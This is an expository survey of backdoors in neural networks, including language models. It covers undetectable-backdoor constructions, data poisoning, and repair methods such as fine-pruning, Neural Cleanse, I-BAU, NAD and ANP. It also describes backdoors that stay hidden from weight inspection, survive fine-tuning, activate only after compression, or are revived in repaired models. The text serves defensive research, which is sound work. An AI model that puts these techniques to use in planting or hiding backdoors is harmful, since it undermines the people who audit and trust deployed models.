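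Their own construction covers deep networks and limits detection even by testers with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, such a tester can beat guessing by at most on the order of √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, that limit would be about 0.1. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the key also lets its holder do something that nobody else can do efficiently.

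Here the attacker can change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could cause a false match in a system that compares inputs. Unlike in the loan example, the attacker can't choose the answer. The proof also requires a first layer that stays random, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs. Most networks in use fail the first condition, because training adjusts all their layers.

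### Trained classifiers and language models

Proving that a backdoored model looks like an honest one requires a mathematical description of honest models. Random weights are easy to describe this way, but nobody has such a description for the weights that ordinary training produces. For this reason, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which extends the approach to modern networks, proves undetectability only in an idealised setting. In its experiments, defences that inspect the weights failed against the backdoor.

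Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, avoid the problem by defining their own reference model. To insert the backdoor, they take an honestly trained image classifier, add a faint signal to some of the weights in its last layers and cover the signal with random noise. The reference is the same classifier with only the noise added. They prove that telling the two models apart is as hard as detecting slightly increased variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates, a standard problem in statistics.

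The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 93.5% and 99.6% for three types of network. Three detectors based on trigger inversion had an average advantage of 0.12 across three image datasets, equivalent to being right 56% of the time when half the models are backdoored.

The proof concerns the limit of very wide layers, and it doesn't rule out every defense. Honest trainers don't normally add this noise, so a model repository could in principle reject any model that shows signs of it, though it would also reject some harmless ones. In the experiments, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a tester who knew the original model's accuracy could notice. A defender who had the original weights could compare the two models, as with Tanveer's edit.

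For language models, the main result is a 2024 backdoor construction by Kalavasis and colleagues. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the construction is far from practical, and even the honest models that the backdoored ones are compared with have to contain scrambled programs. A scrambled program inside an ordinary language model would itself be suspicious.

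### Attackers who control only the data

All of these constructions need a dishonest trainer or someone who can edit the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. Such an attacker relies on the training procedure to learn, from labelled examples, the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender can run the same procedure, so if 500 labelled examples were enough for the attacker, 500 similar ones are enough for the defender to reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way.

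Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The weak point is that the defender needs 500 examples, correctly labelled as triggered or not and drawn from the same distribution the attacker used. Having the weights doesn't provide them. A defender might collect some after an incident or use trigger inversion to generate labels, but in Kaneko's experiments trigger inversion needed more examples as the rule became more complex. The theorem also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule, so it doesn't cover every clean-label attack. It concerns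 only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Defenders also need to distinguish a backdoor from something the model was supposed to learn. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other photographs then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". This is a backdoor by the usual definition, but a dataset in which cats often wear hats could easily arise by accident, and a model trained on it would behave the same way.

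Trigger inversion could flag a backdoor in a model that no one has attacked, because ordinary features can act like triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image can make a standard ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Earlier work had found that antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models, making them predict "deer".

This argument rests on examples and is not a theorem, but it explains why so many defences fail against adaptive attackers. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, but an attacker can design poison that blends in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean data, which is false for a well-made clean-label attack. Even Levine and Feizi's certificates depend on the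 assumption that features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy. Rare features often matter too, which helps explain why those certificates reduce accuracy so much.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. By this measure, a rare dog breed is a stronger feature than grass, because one more photograph of the breed improves the model's output on that breed a lot, while one more photograph with grass changes little. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

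To illustrate the measure on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset, but their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less computation. The algorithm removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. Every dataset has a strongest feature, so on clean data it would presumably remove useful examples. It also needs the training data, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it.

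### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

An attacker who wants to use a backdoor eventually has to show the model a triggered input. A defender could wait for that moment and judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this situation as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class.
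2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each with probability one half, and must say which. It sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs labelled by that function.

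The attacker may edit the function in any way, so the game covers altered weights as well as poisoned data. The trigger is picked at random, which favours the defender, since real attackers choose their own. But without this rule the game would be hopeless for the defender, because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing both functions could make *f* the strange one and *f*\* the normal one, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

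A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every game if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, and equals the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers.

The defender can win by learning a fresh copy of the suspect function. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects at most one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. The sample has about an 82% chance of containing none of the affected inputs. The defender does this a thousand times with fresh samples, then takes a majority vote of the new functions' outputs on the input it received. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender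 answers that it has *f*\*. The proof guarantees the defender at least a 98% chance of winning.

This resembles the vote in Deep Partition Aggregation, but the defender doesn't need the original training data. The method does need a class that isn't too flexible. If a large network had a VC dimension of a billion, the same calculation would require a backdoor that affects at most one input in a trillion, and each of the thousand samples would need 200 billion inputs. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

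An efficient defender can use the same vote whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. Sometimes the defender can do better by looking at how the function computes its answer. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, and the original and backdoored trees disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion).

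If the trigger reaches a leaf after *a* questions in one tree and *b* in the other, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions. That is at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*), so *a* + *b* must be at least 40, and one of the two leaves must be at least 20 questions deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender only has to count the questions and flag any input that reaches 20.

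The other extreme is the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers roughly everything a computer can calculate in reasonable time. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on this class, even when given the trigger. In the proof, the attacker takes a scrambled function whose outputs look random and changes only one output. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a function like this, but a malicious trainer could in principle build one into a large network. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which lie between the two extremes.

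### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can always remove a backdoor, even an undetectable one, by discarding the model and training a new one on trusted data. The important question is whether any method that takes less work can also remove it.

Further training, the obvious remedy, can fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into another of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives exactly the same answers and that gradient descent cannot change. The conversion builds redundancy into the weights, so changing any single weight does not affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the error, so no weight changes.

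No amount of fine-tuning would remove a backdoor from such a network, because fine-tuning would not change the network at all. A defender would soon notice this and could try something other than gradient descent, such as changing many weights at once. The paper does not establish whether its backdoors that are hidden from testers who have the weights can also survive fine-tuning. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers, the attack success rate (ASR) fell in only some cases.

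Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a defender can neutralise small triggers by averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. This keeps the model accurate if the correct answers change smoothly with the input. But the noise has to be larger than the change the trigger makes, so an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the suspect model at random points across the whole input space, not just near the input in question. Their method removes a backdoor without having to detect it, which they compare to washing germs off one's hands. It works when the correct answers follow a simple enough rule.

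In the linear case, the correct answer is close to a weighted sum of *n* input numbers plus a constant. The suspect model is accurate on nearly all inputs, but the attacker may have made it arbitrarily wrong on the rest, including the input *x*\* that the defender cares about. If the constant is zero, the answer at *x*\* equals the answer at a random point *u* plus the answer at *x*\* − *u*, so the defender could query the model at those two points and add the results. But *x*\* − *u* depends on *x*\*, which the attacker chose, so it may fall where the model is wrong or outside the range of valid inputs.

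The 2024 method instead draws two points on a straight line with *x*\*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly random. The model is probably accurate at both. Suppose they lie 3 and 5 units from *x*\* in the same direction, and the model's predictions there are 16 and 20. The prediction rises by 2 per unit, so the answer at *x*\* should be 16 − 3 × 2 = 10. The defender never queries the model at *x*\*, so the result would be the same even if the model's answer there were 500.

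Some draws will hit a corrupted point, so the defender repeats the procedure and takes the median. If five repetitions give 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.4 and 73, the answer is 10.1. The number of queries doesn't grow with *n*, and the repair itself needs no clean data. Fitting a new linear model would take at least on the order of *n* examples.

However, this method magnifies small errors. If the two predictions had been 16.1 and 19.9, each off by 0.1, the answer would have been 10.4. The problem gets worse with more input numbers, because random points then tend to lie far from *x*\* and close to each other, so the defender has to extrapolate a long way from a short segment. To guarantee an answer within 1 of the correct one with 1,000 input numbers, the theorem requires the suspect model to be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. A refined version reduces this error growth somewhat if the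 noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some clean examples.

The same idea works for polynomials of degree *k*, using *k* + 1 points on the line, but the error can grow by a factor on the order of (*nk*²)^*k*, where *n* is the number of variables. For a quadratic in 1,000 variables, this factor is about 16 million.

The third class that Goldwasser and colleagues cover is for yes-or-no questions about uniformly random strings of bits. Its functions are weighted sums of a few parities (whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even), with no very small weights. Shallow decision trees belong to this class. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean examples. This produces an entirely new model over which the attacker has almost no influence. However, for decision trees that ask at most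 seven questions about a 128-bit string, the theorem requires a suspect model that is wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million.

These methods treat the model as a black box, so it doesn't matter how the attacker hid the backdoor. They would work even against the signature construction if the correct answers had the right form. They guarantee an answer that is accurate on average and that the attacker can hardly influence, but not that the answer is right for every input.

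Some structure of this kind is necessary, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that if the correct answers follow no pattern at all, removing a backdoor with queries alone takes about as many examples as training a new model. Photographs and text do have patterns, but nobody has shown that these methods could use them. The proofs therefore leave open whether an ordinary image classifier or language model can be repaired with fewer examples than training a new one would take, and the evidence on that comes from experiments.

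## Experiments on image classifiers: repairing a model after training

In a typical repair experiment, researchers plant a backdoor in an image classifier, apply a repair that uses only the weights and a small set of clean images, and compare the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy before and after. The standard repairs date from 2018 to 2023, and researchers still use them as baselines for new methods.

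### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is to continue training on clean images, which doesn't reinforce a backdoor but may not remove it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested this on three backdoored networks. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% on a face recogniser, but only from 77% to 43.5% on a spoken-digit recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign recogniser.

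Their explanation depends on how the neurons in these networks, the small units that make up each layer, compute their outputs. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. A neuron that responds only to the trigger therefore outputs zero on every clean image. Small changes to its weights don't alter that output or the error, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

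A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, removes more of the backdoor but also more of what the model has usefully learned. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers on 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set. Doubling the learning rate reduced the average ASR across six attacks from 12.4% to 3.0%, but doubled the loss of clean accuracy from 3.5 to 7.0 percentage points.

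Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues proposed, deletes idle neurons and then fine-tunes the network. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans for local patterns). The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops too far. When accuracy was allowed to fall by about four percentage points, pruning alone cut the attack success rate to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning then restored the lost accuracy and brought the rates to 0%, 2% and 29%. The traffic-sign figure is high partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack.

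An attacker who expects pruning can force the backdoor to share neurons with the model's ordinary behaviour and leave idle neurons as decoys. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the face recogniser, pruning alone did not weaken the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. But fine-tuning can change neurons that are active on clean images, so the full method still reduced the ASR to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs.

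Fine-pruning did much worse on a smaller network. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, found that it left an average attack success rate of 67% across six attacks, compared with 37% for fine-tuning alone. They suspect that the last convolutional layer had so few neurons that most served both the backdoor and ordinary classification.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the trigger. For each class, the defender uses gradient descent to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to any clean image it is pasted onto. In a backdoored model, the patch for the attacker's target class should be unusually small, because the attacker has already built a shortcut to that class. The defender then pastes this patch onto clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them so that it learns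 to ignore the patch.

The method needs a rule for what counts as unusually small. Suppose the search on a CIFAR-10 model produces these invented patch sizes:

| Class | Patch size (pixels) | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 68 |
| Automobile | 85 | 5 |
| Bird | 72 | 8 |
| Cat | 69 | 11 |
| Deer | 58 | 22 |
| Dog | 78 | 2 |
| Frog | 82 | 2 |
| Horse | 89 | 9 |
| Ship | 104 | 24 |
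| Truck | 92 | 12 |

The median size is 80 pixels, and the median of the distances in the last column is 10. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which is used as a standard deviation (for bell-shaped data, the two are equal). The defender flags any class whose patch is more than two of these units below the median. The airplane patch is 68 / 14.8 = 4.6 units below, so the defender flags "airplane". The deer patch is only 1.5 units below. The ship patch is 1.6 units above, and the defender never flags a class for having a large patch.

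Using medians makes the test hard to distort with one extreme value, but doesn't help if the attacker has given every class its own trigger, because all ten patches would then be small and none would stand out. The test can also flag a clean model if an ordinary feature acts like a trigger, as antlers can for "deer".

Neural Cleanse can also fail on large or subtle triggers. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 3% for three of them. For the other four, including one that blends a faint picture over the whole image and one that slightly warps it, the ASR was at least 97% and did not change at all, presumably because no class stood out and the model was therefore not repaired.

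Neural Cleanse finds a patch first and trains against it afterwards. As the weights change, however, a different pattern may become the most damaging one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore combined the two steps into a single problem. Their method, I-BAU, looks for the weights θ that minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *C* of (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ)

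Here *x*ᵢ is one of *n* clean images, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, *f*_θ is the model, *L* measures its error, and δ is a pattern whose size is at most *C*. The defender wants the model to stay accurate under the worst permitted pattern. The same δ is applied to all *n* images, as a trigger would be. Any wrong answer counts as an error, so the defender doesn't need to search class by class and can deal with several target classes at once.

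The obvious way to solve this is to alternate between finding the worst δ and training against it. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times, the ASR fell slowly and erratically. I-BAU corrects each update with an estimate of how the worst pattern will shift as the weights change. Zeng and colleagues reported that I-BAU still worked with 100 clean images, while all six rival methods failed, and that against attacks with one target class it was more than 13 times faster than the fastest rival. It still assumes that the trigger is a pattern of limited size added to the image.

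A newer method searches inside the network, not among pixels. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, work with the last hidden layer, whose output the final layer converts into class scores by taking weighted sums. For each class *k*, they look for the shortest vector *s* that makes the model choose *k* for every clean image when they add it to that layer's output:

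minimise ½‖*s*‖² subject to (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · (*h*ᵢ + *s*) + *b*ₖ − *b*ⱼ ≥ 0 for every image *i* and every other class *j*

Here *h*ᵢ is the layer's output for image *i*, and *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the final layer's weights and constant for class *k*. Each condition requires class *k* to score at least as high as class *j*. The paper leaves out the constants. This problem is convex, so standard software can reliably find the best solution, whereas a search for pixels can get stuck on a poor one. In the backdoored models, the vector for the target class closely resembled the change that the real trigger caused.

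Iwahana and colleagues identify that class by calculating how many standard deviations each vector's length lies below the mean. The target class had the shortest vector for all six attacks on all three datasets. They used a threshold of −2 for CIFAR-10, where the patch attack scored −2.35 and the lowest class in a clean model scored −1.48. With ten classes, no value can lie more than three standard deviations below the mean, so there is little room between a clean model and a backdoored one. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and the clean model's lowest score there was −2.45, so they needed a different threshold of −3.5.

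They then fine-tuned each model to give the correct label both with and without the vector, using 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The simple patch attack was the hardest to remove, with an ASR of 10.9% after repair. The method assumes a single target class, and they leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

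### Repairs that do not look for a trigger

Other methods change how the defender fine-tunes or prunes, and assume little about the trigger's form. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images to serve as the "teacher". The defender then fine-tunes the original model, the "student", to classify the clean images correctly and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher does.

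To compare the two, the defender calculates an attention map for several layers of each network. Each layer has many channels, which look for different patterns at every position in the image. Squaring the outputs of all the channels at one position and adding them up shows how strongly the layer responds there. The student's training minimises

classification error + β × (sum of the differences between the two networks' attention maps)

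after scaling each map to the same overall size. With 5% of the training data, the average ASR across six attacks fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, at a cost of 2.7 percentage points of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning alone left it at 37.4%, so the student usually ended up cleaner than a model repaired the way its teacher was. However, Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

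Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes sensitive neurons rather than idle ones. Wu and Wang scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a small percentage, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored models failed under smaller changes than a clean model did, and most of their errors were in favor of the attacker's target class, even though no trigger was present. This is probably because a slight increase can activate neurons that normally respond to the trigger.

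ANP turns this into a repair by giving each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. The defender adjusts the masks to minimise

α × (error on clean images) + (1 − α) × (highest error that small changes to the neurons can cause)

and then deletes the neurons whose masks end up below a threshold. A higher α favours clean accuracy, while a lower one favours removing the backdoor. ResNet-18, a common image network, has only 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so there are few numbers to learn and 500 clean images were enough. The ASR after repair was between 0.3% and 4.0% for the six attacks, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. The method did much worse in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, which left an average ASR of 49% on CIFAR-10 even with more clean data.

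Channel Lipschitz pruning (2022) needs no data, so someone who downloads a model and has no clean images could still use it. The defender uses the weights to calculate an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the channel can magnify a change in its input. A trigger is often a small change to the image that has to cause a large change in the answer, so the defender deletes channels whose bound is far above the average for their layer. When Iwahana and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, ASR averaged 29% and clean accuracy fell to an average of 76%. In one case, the pruned model did no better than guessing, while the backdoor still worked every time.

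Two fine-tuning methods from 2023 are designed to change the weights more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The method is meant to shrink the weights of backdoor neurons, which are often unusually large. Feature-shift tuning (FST) replaces the final layer's weights with random ones and, during fine-tuning, penalises similarity to the old ones. The earlier layers then have to change as well, because their old outputs no longer suit the final layer.

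In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack success rate averaged 4.4% after FT-SAM and 2.4% after FST. Iwahana and colleagues found a similar rate after FT-SAM (2.0%) but 40% after FST, which had no effect on their simple patch attack.

### Backdoors that appear only after compression

Developers often compress a finished model to run it on cheaper hardware, by rounding its weights (quantisation) or deleting some of them (pruning). An attacker can design a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is compressed. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested a model whose attack success rate was 0.40% as delivered and 99.99% after 50% pruning, so testing the original model with the trigger would not have exposed the backdoor.

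In their 2026 method, the defender first damages a copy of the model by training it to give wrong answers on clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This mostly suppresses ordinary neurons and leaves the backdoor neurons largely intact, so the class that the damaged copy favours is probably the attacker's target. They report that this identified the right class in every test.

The defender then returns to the original model and widens the gap between the target class and its competitors. If *z*_c is the score of the target class and *z*_max is the highest score among the others, the penalty for each clean image from another class is

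max(0, *z*_c − *z*_max + 3)

Suppose a picture of a frog scores 9 for "frog" and 7.5 for "airplane", the target. A trigger that adds 2 to the airplane score would change the answer. The penalty is 1.5 because the gap between the scores is 1.5 short of the required 3. Training reduces the penalty to zero by widening the gap to at least 3, which makes that trigger too weak to change the answer. A stronger trigger could still succeed, since the method controls the gap on clean images but doesn't limit how much a trigger can add.

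Pushing down the airplane score also makes the model bad at recognising real airplanes, so the defender fine-tunes it on all classes. Before fine-tuning, they find the features whose weights for "airplane" changed most and delete them from the final layer. This is meant to stop the backdoor from returning during fine-tuning.

With about 1% clean data, the method cut the average ASR for nine ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. On ImageNet, it cut the ASR from 94.2% to 0.7% across seven attacks. For three backdoors that appear after compression, it cut the average ASR from 99.8% to 0.7%, while fine-pruning left two of the three above 80%. These are some of the best results for any repair, although they come from the method's designers.

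### Dormant backdoors in repaired models

Ordinary backdoors may also survive a repair that leaves the ASR low. To look for them, Zhu and colleagues identified the neurons in each backdoored model whose outputs changed most when the trigger appeared. They then measured how similarly those neurons responded to triggered images before and after the repair. Their measure, the backdoor existence coefficient, is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the backdoored model.

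Many repaired models scored high even though their ASR was close to zero. They still reacted to the trigger internally, but the reaction no longer determined the prediction. Scores were especially high for FST, perhaps because it mainly disrupts the final layer and leaves much of the reaction in earlier layers intact. They were lower for FT-SAM and I-BAU.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether a slightly altered trigger could make the backdoor work again. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 5% of its range. The table shows the average results on CIFAR-10 for five of the six repairs they tested and for models that never had a backdoor.

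| Model | ASR, original trigger | ASR, altered trigger (attacker has the weights) | ASR, altered trigger (attacker can only send queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Never backdoored | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The last row weakens the argument considerably. Small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image classifier, and on CIFAR-10 they fooled honest models nearly as often as repaired ones. An attacker who could only send queries succeeded 59.9% of the time on average across all six repairs, less than three percentage points above the rate for honest models. The gap was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where an attacker with the weights succeeded 71% of the time on repaired models and 40% on honest ones. With queries only, the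 rates were 41% and 14%. So leftover traces of a backdoor do seem to help an attacker, but by much less than the jump from 2.4% to 96.5% suggests.

One possible remedy is to add random noise to every query, but noise strong enough to bring clean accuracy down to about 70% still left the ASR between 57% and 75%. Another is to design repairs that reduce the existence coefficient as well as the ASR. A defender can't do this directly, because calculating the coefficient requires triggered images and a version of the model trained without poisoned data.

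### How quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor

Someone may later fine-tune a repaired model for a new task, using data that an attacker can reach. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on models repaired with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and a newer trigger-inversion method. They briefly trained the repaired models on 1,000 images, only a few of which had the original trigger and the attacker's label.

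All the repaired models quickly relearned the backdoor. The ASR rose by about 82 percentage points on average after ANP and by 85 after FST, which four of the same authors had proposed a year earlier. Clean models given the same training did not acquire the backdoor. This control makes the result more convincing than the altered-trigger experiments, because it shows that the few poisoned images were not enough to create a backdoor on their own, so something left over from the original backdoor must have helped.

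Min and colleagues also tried an ideal repair, in which the defender has the real trigger and fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels. On a CIFAR-10 network with a 5% poison rate, the average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and rose only to 2.2% after retraining. So a repair can resist relearning if the defender knows the exact trigger.

To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one in varying proportions, using linear interpolation. With the ordinary repairs, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the ideal repair, it stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The ordinary repairs had apparently stopped at the first weights they reached with a low ASR. These were still close to the backdoored model, so a little retraining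 was enough to bring the backdoor back.

Path-Aware Minimization tries to move the model further from the backdoored model. The defender first reconstructs an approximate trigger and pastes it onto clean images with their correct labels. At each training step, the defender calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. Training therefore continues to counteract the backdoor even after the attack success rate at the current weights is low.

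On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average ASR was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where retraining raised the ASR from 1.6% to 7.5% and the repair reduced clean accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The step size on CIFAR-10 varied by attack, but in the paper's experiments the exact size mattered little above a certain point. The paper suggests choosing one that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed minimum. The method depends on reconstructing the trigger reasonably well, so it may not help against triggers that the reconstruction misses.

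Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors by altering triggered images without changing the model's weights, which raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. Their first version of these alterations also worked on models without a backdoor, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. After they added a penalty to prevent this, the alterations rarely worked on such models.

The newer repairs may do better on these tests, but the main experiments by Iwahana and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues don't include relearning from triggered images. Defenders can't easily run this test on their own models, because it requires the real trigger. At most, they can choose a repair that has passed it on models with known backdoors.

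## Experiments on training with poisoned data

A defender who has the training data can try to keep a backdoor from forming, so that no traces remain for an attacker to revive. For example, a company that buys more labelled images than it can check controls the training, but it doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the images and may have no trusted ones for comparison. Other training methods lack the proofs that partition voting and differential privacy provide, but in experiments they reduce accuracy much less than those two usually do.

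Someone who receives only the finished weights can't use any of these methods. The methods either rely on the model's error on each example during training, which the weights don't record, or change the training itself.

### Why poisoned examples stand out early

Most of these methods start from an observation in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021). The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the model's loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to an example's label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

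For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of them, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. A trigger usually looks much the same in every image, while real airplanes vary, so the model can fit thousands of poisoned images by learning one simple rule.

The obvious defence is to delete every example whose loss falls below some threshold early on. These invented losses show what goes wrong:

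| Training image | Poisoned? | Loss after 3 passes | Loss after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with a white square, labelled "airplane" | Yes | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Cat with a white square, labelled "airplane" | Yes | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Dog with the square on a white wall, labelled "airplane" | Yes | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Airplane in a blue sky | No | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Frog on a leaf | No | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Truck seen from behind | No | 1.60 | 0.30 |
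| Bird half hidden by a branch | No | 2.30 | 0.90 |

After three passes, a threshold of 0.5 removes the poisoned frog and cat but misses the poisoned dog and deletes the real airplane. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 keeps the airplane but still misses the dog, and raising it to 1.0 removes both. After 20 passes, a threshold of 0.5 would delete everything except the bird. Missing a few poisoned images can be serious, because some of the attacks that Li and colleagues studied succeed with only 50 or 100.

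### Isolating a few examples and unlearning them

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) has two stages. In the first, the defender minimises

sign(loss − γ) × loss

for each example, with γ set to 0.5. Above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up, which is called gradient ascent. Clean examples therefore hover around 0.5, while the model learns the trigger so quickly that most poisoned examples slip well below it. The defender then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

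On CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, so if the attacker poisoned 5,000, at least 4,500 are still in the training set. The second stage has to deal with those as well. The defender minimises

(average loss on the remaining examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples)

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the labels of the isolated images. Since the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, breaking the link between the two for 500 of them also weakens it for the others. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the data was enough even when half of it was poisoned, and that across ten attacks the models were almost as accurate as models trained on clean data.

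Later experiments were less favourable to ABL. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) tried six values of γ for each attack and kept the best, which a real defender couldn't do. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, ABL brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 7% for five of six attacks, but left it at 56% for WaNet, which slightly warps the image. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 88.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell by about ten percentage points, and an attack that blends faint noise into the image still worked 99.99% of the time.

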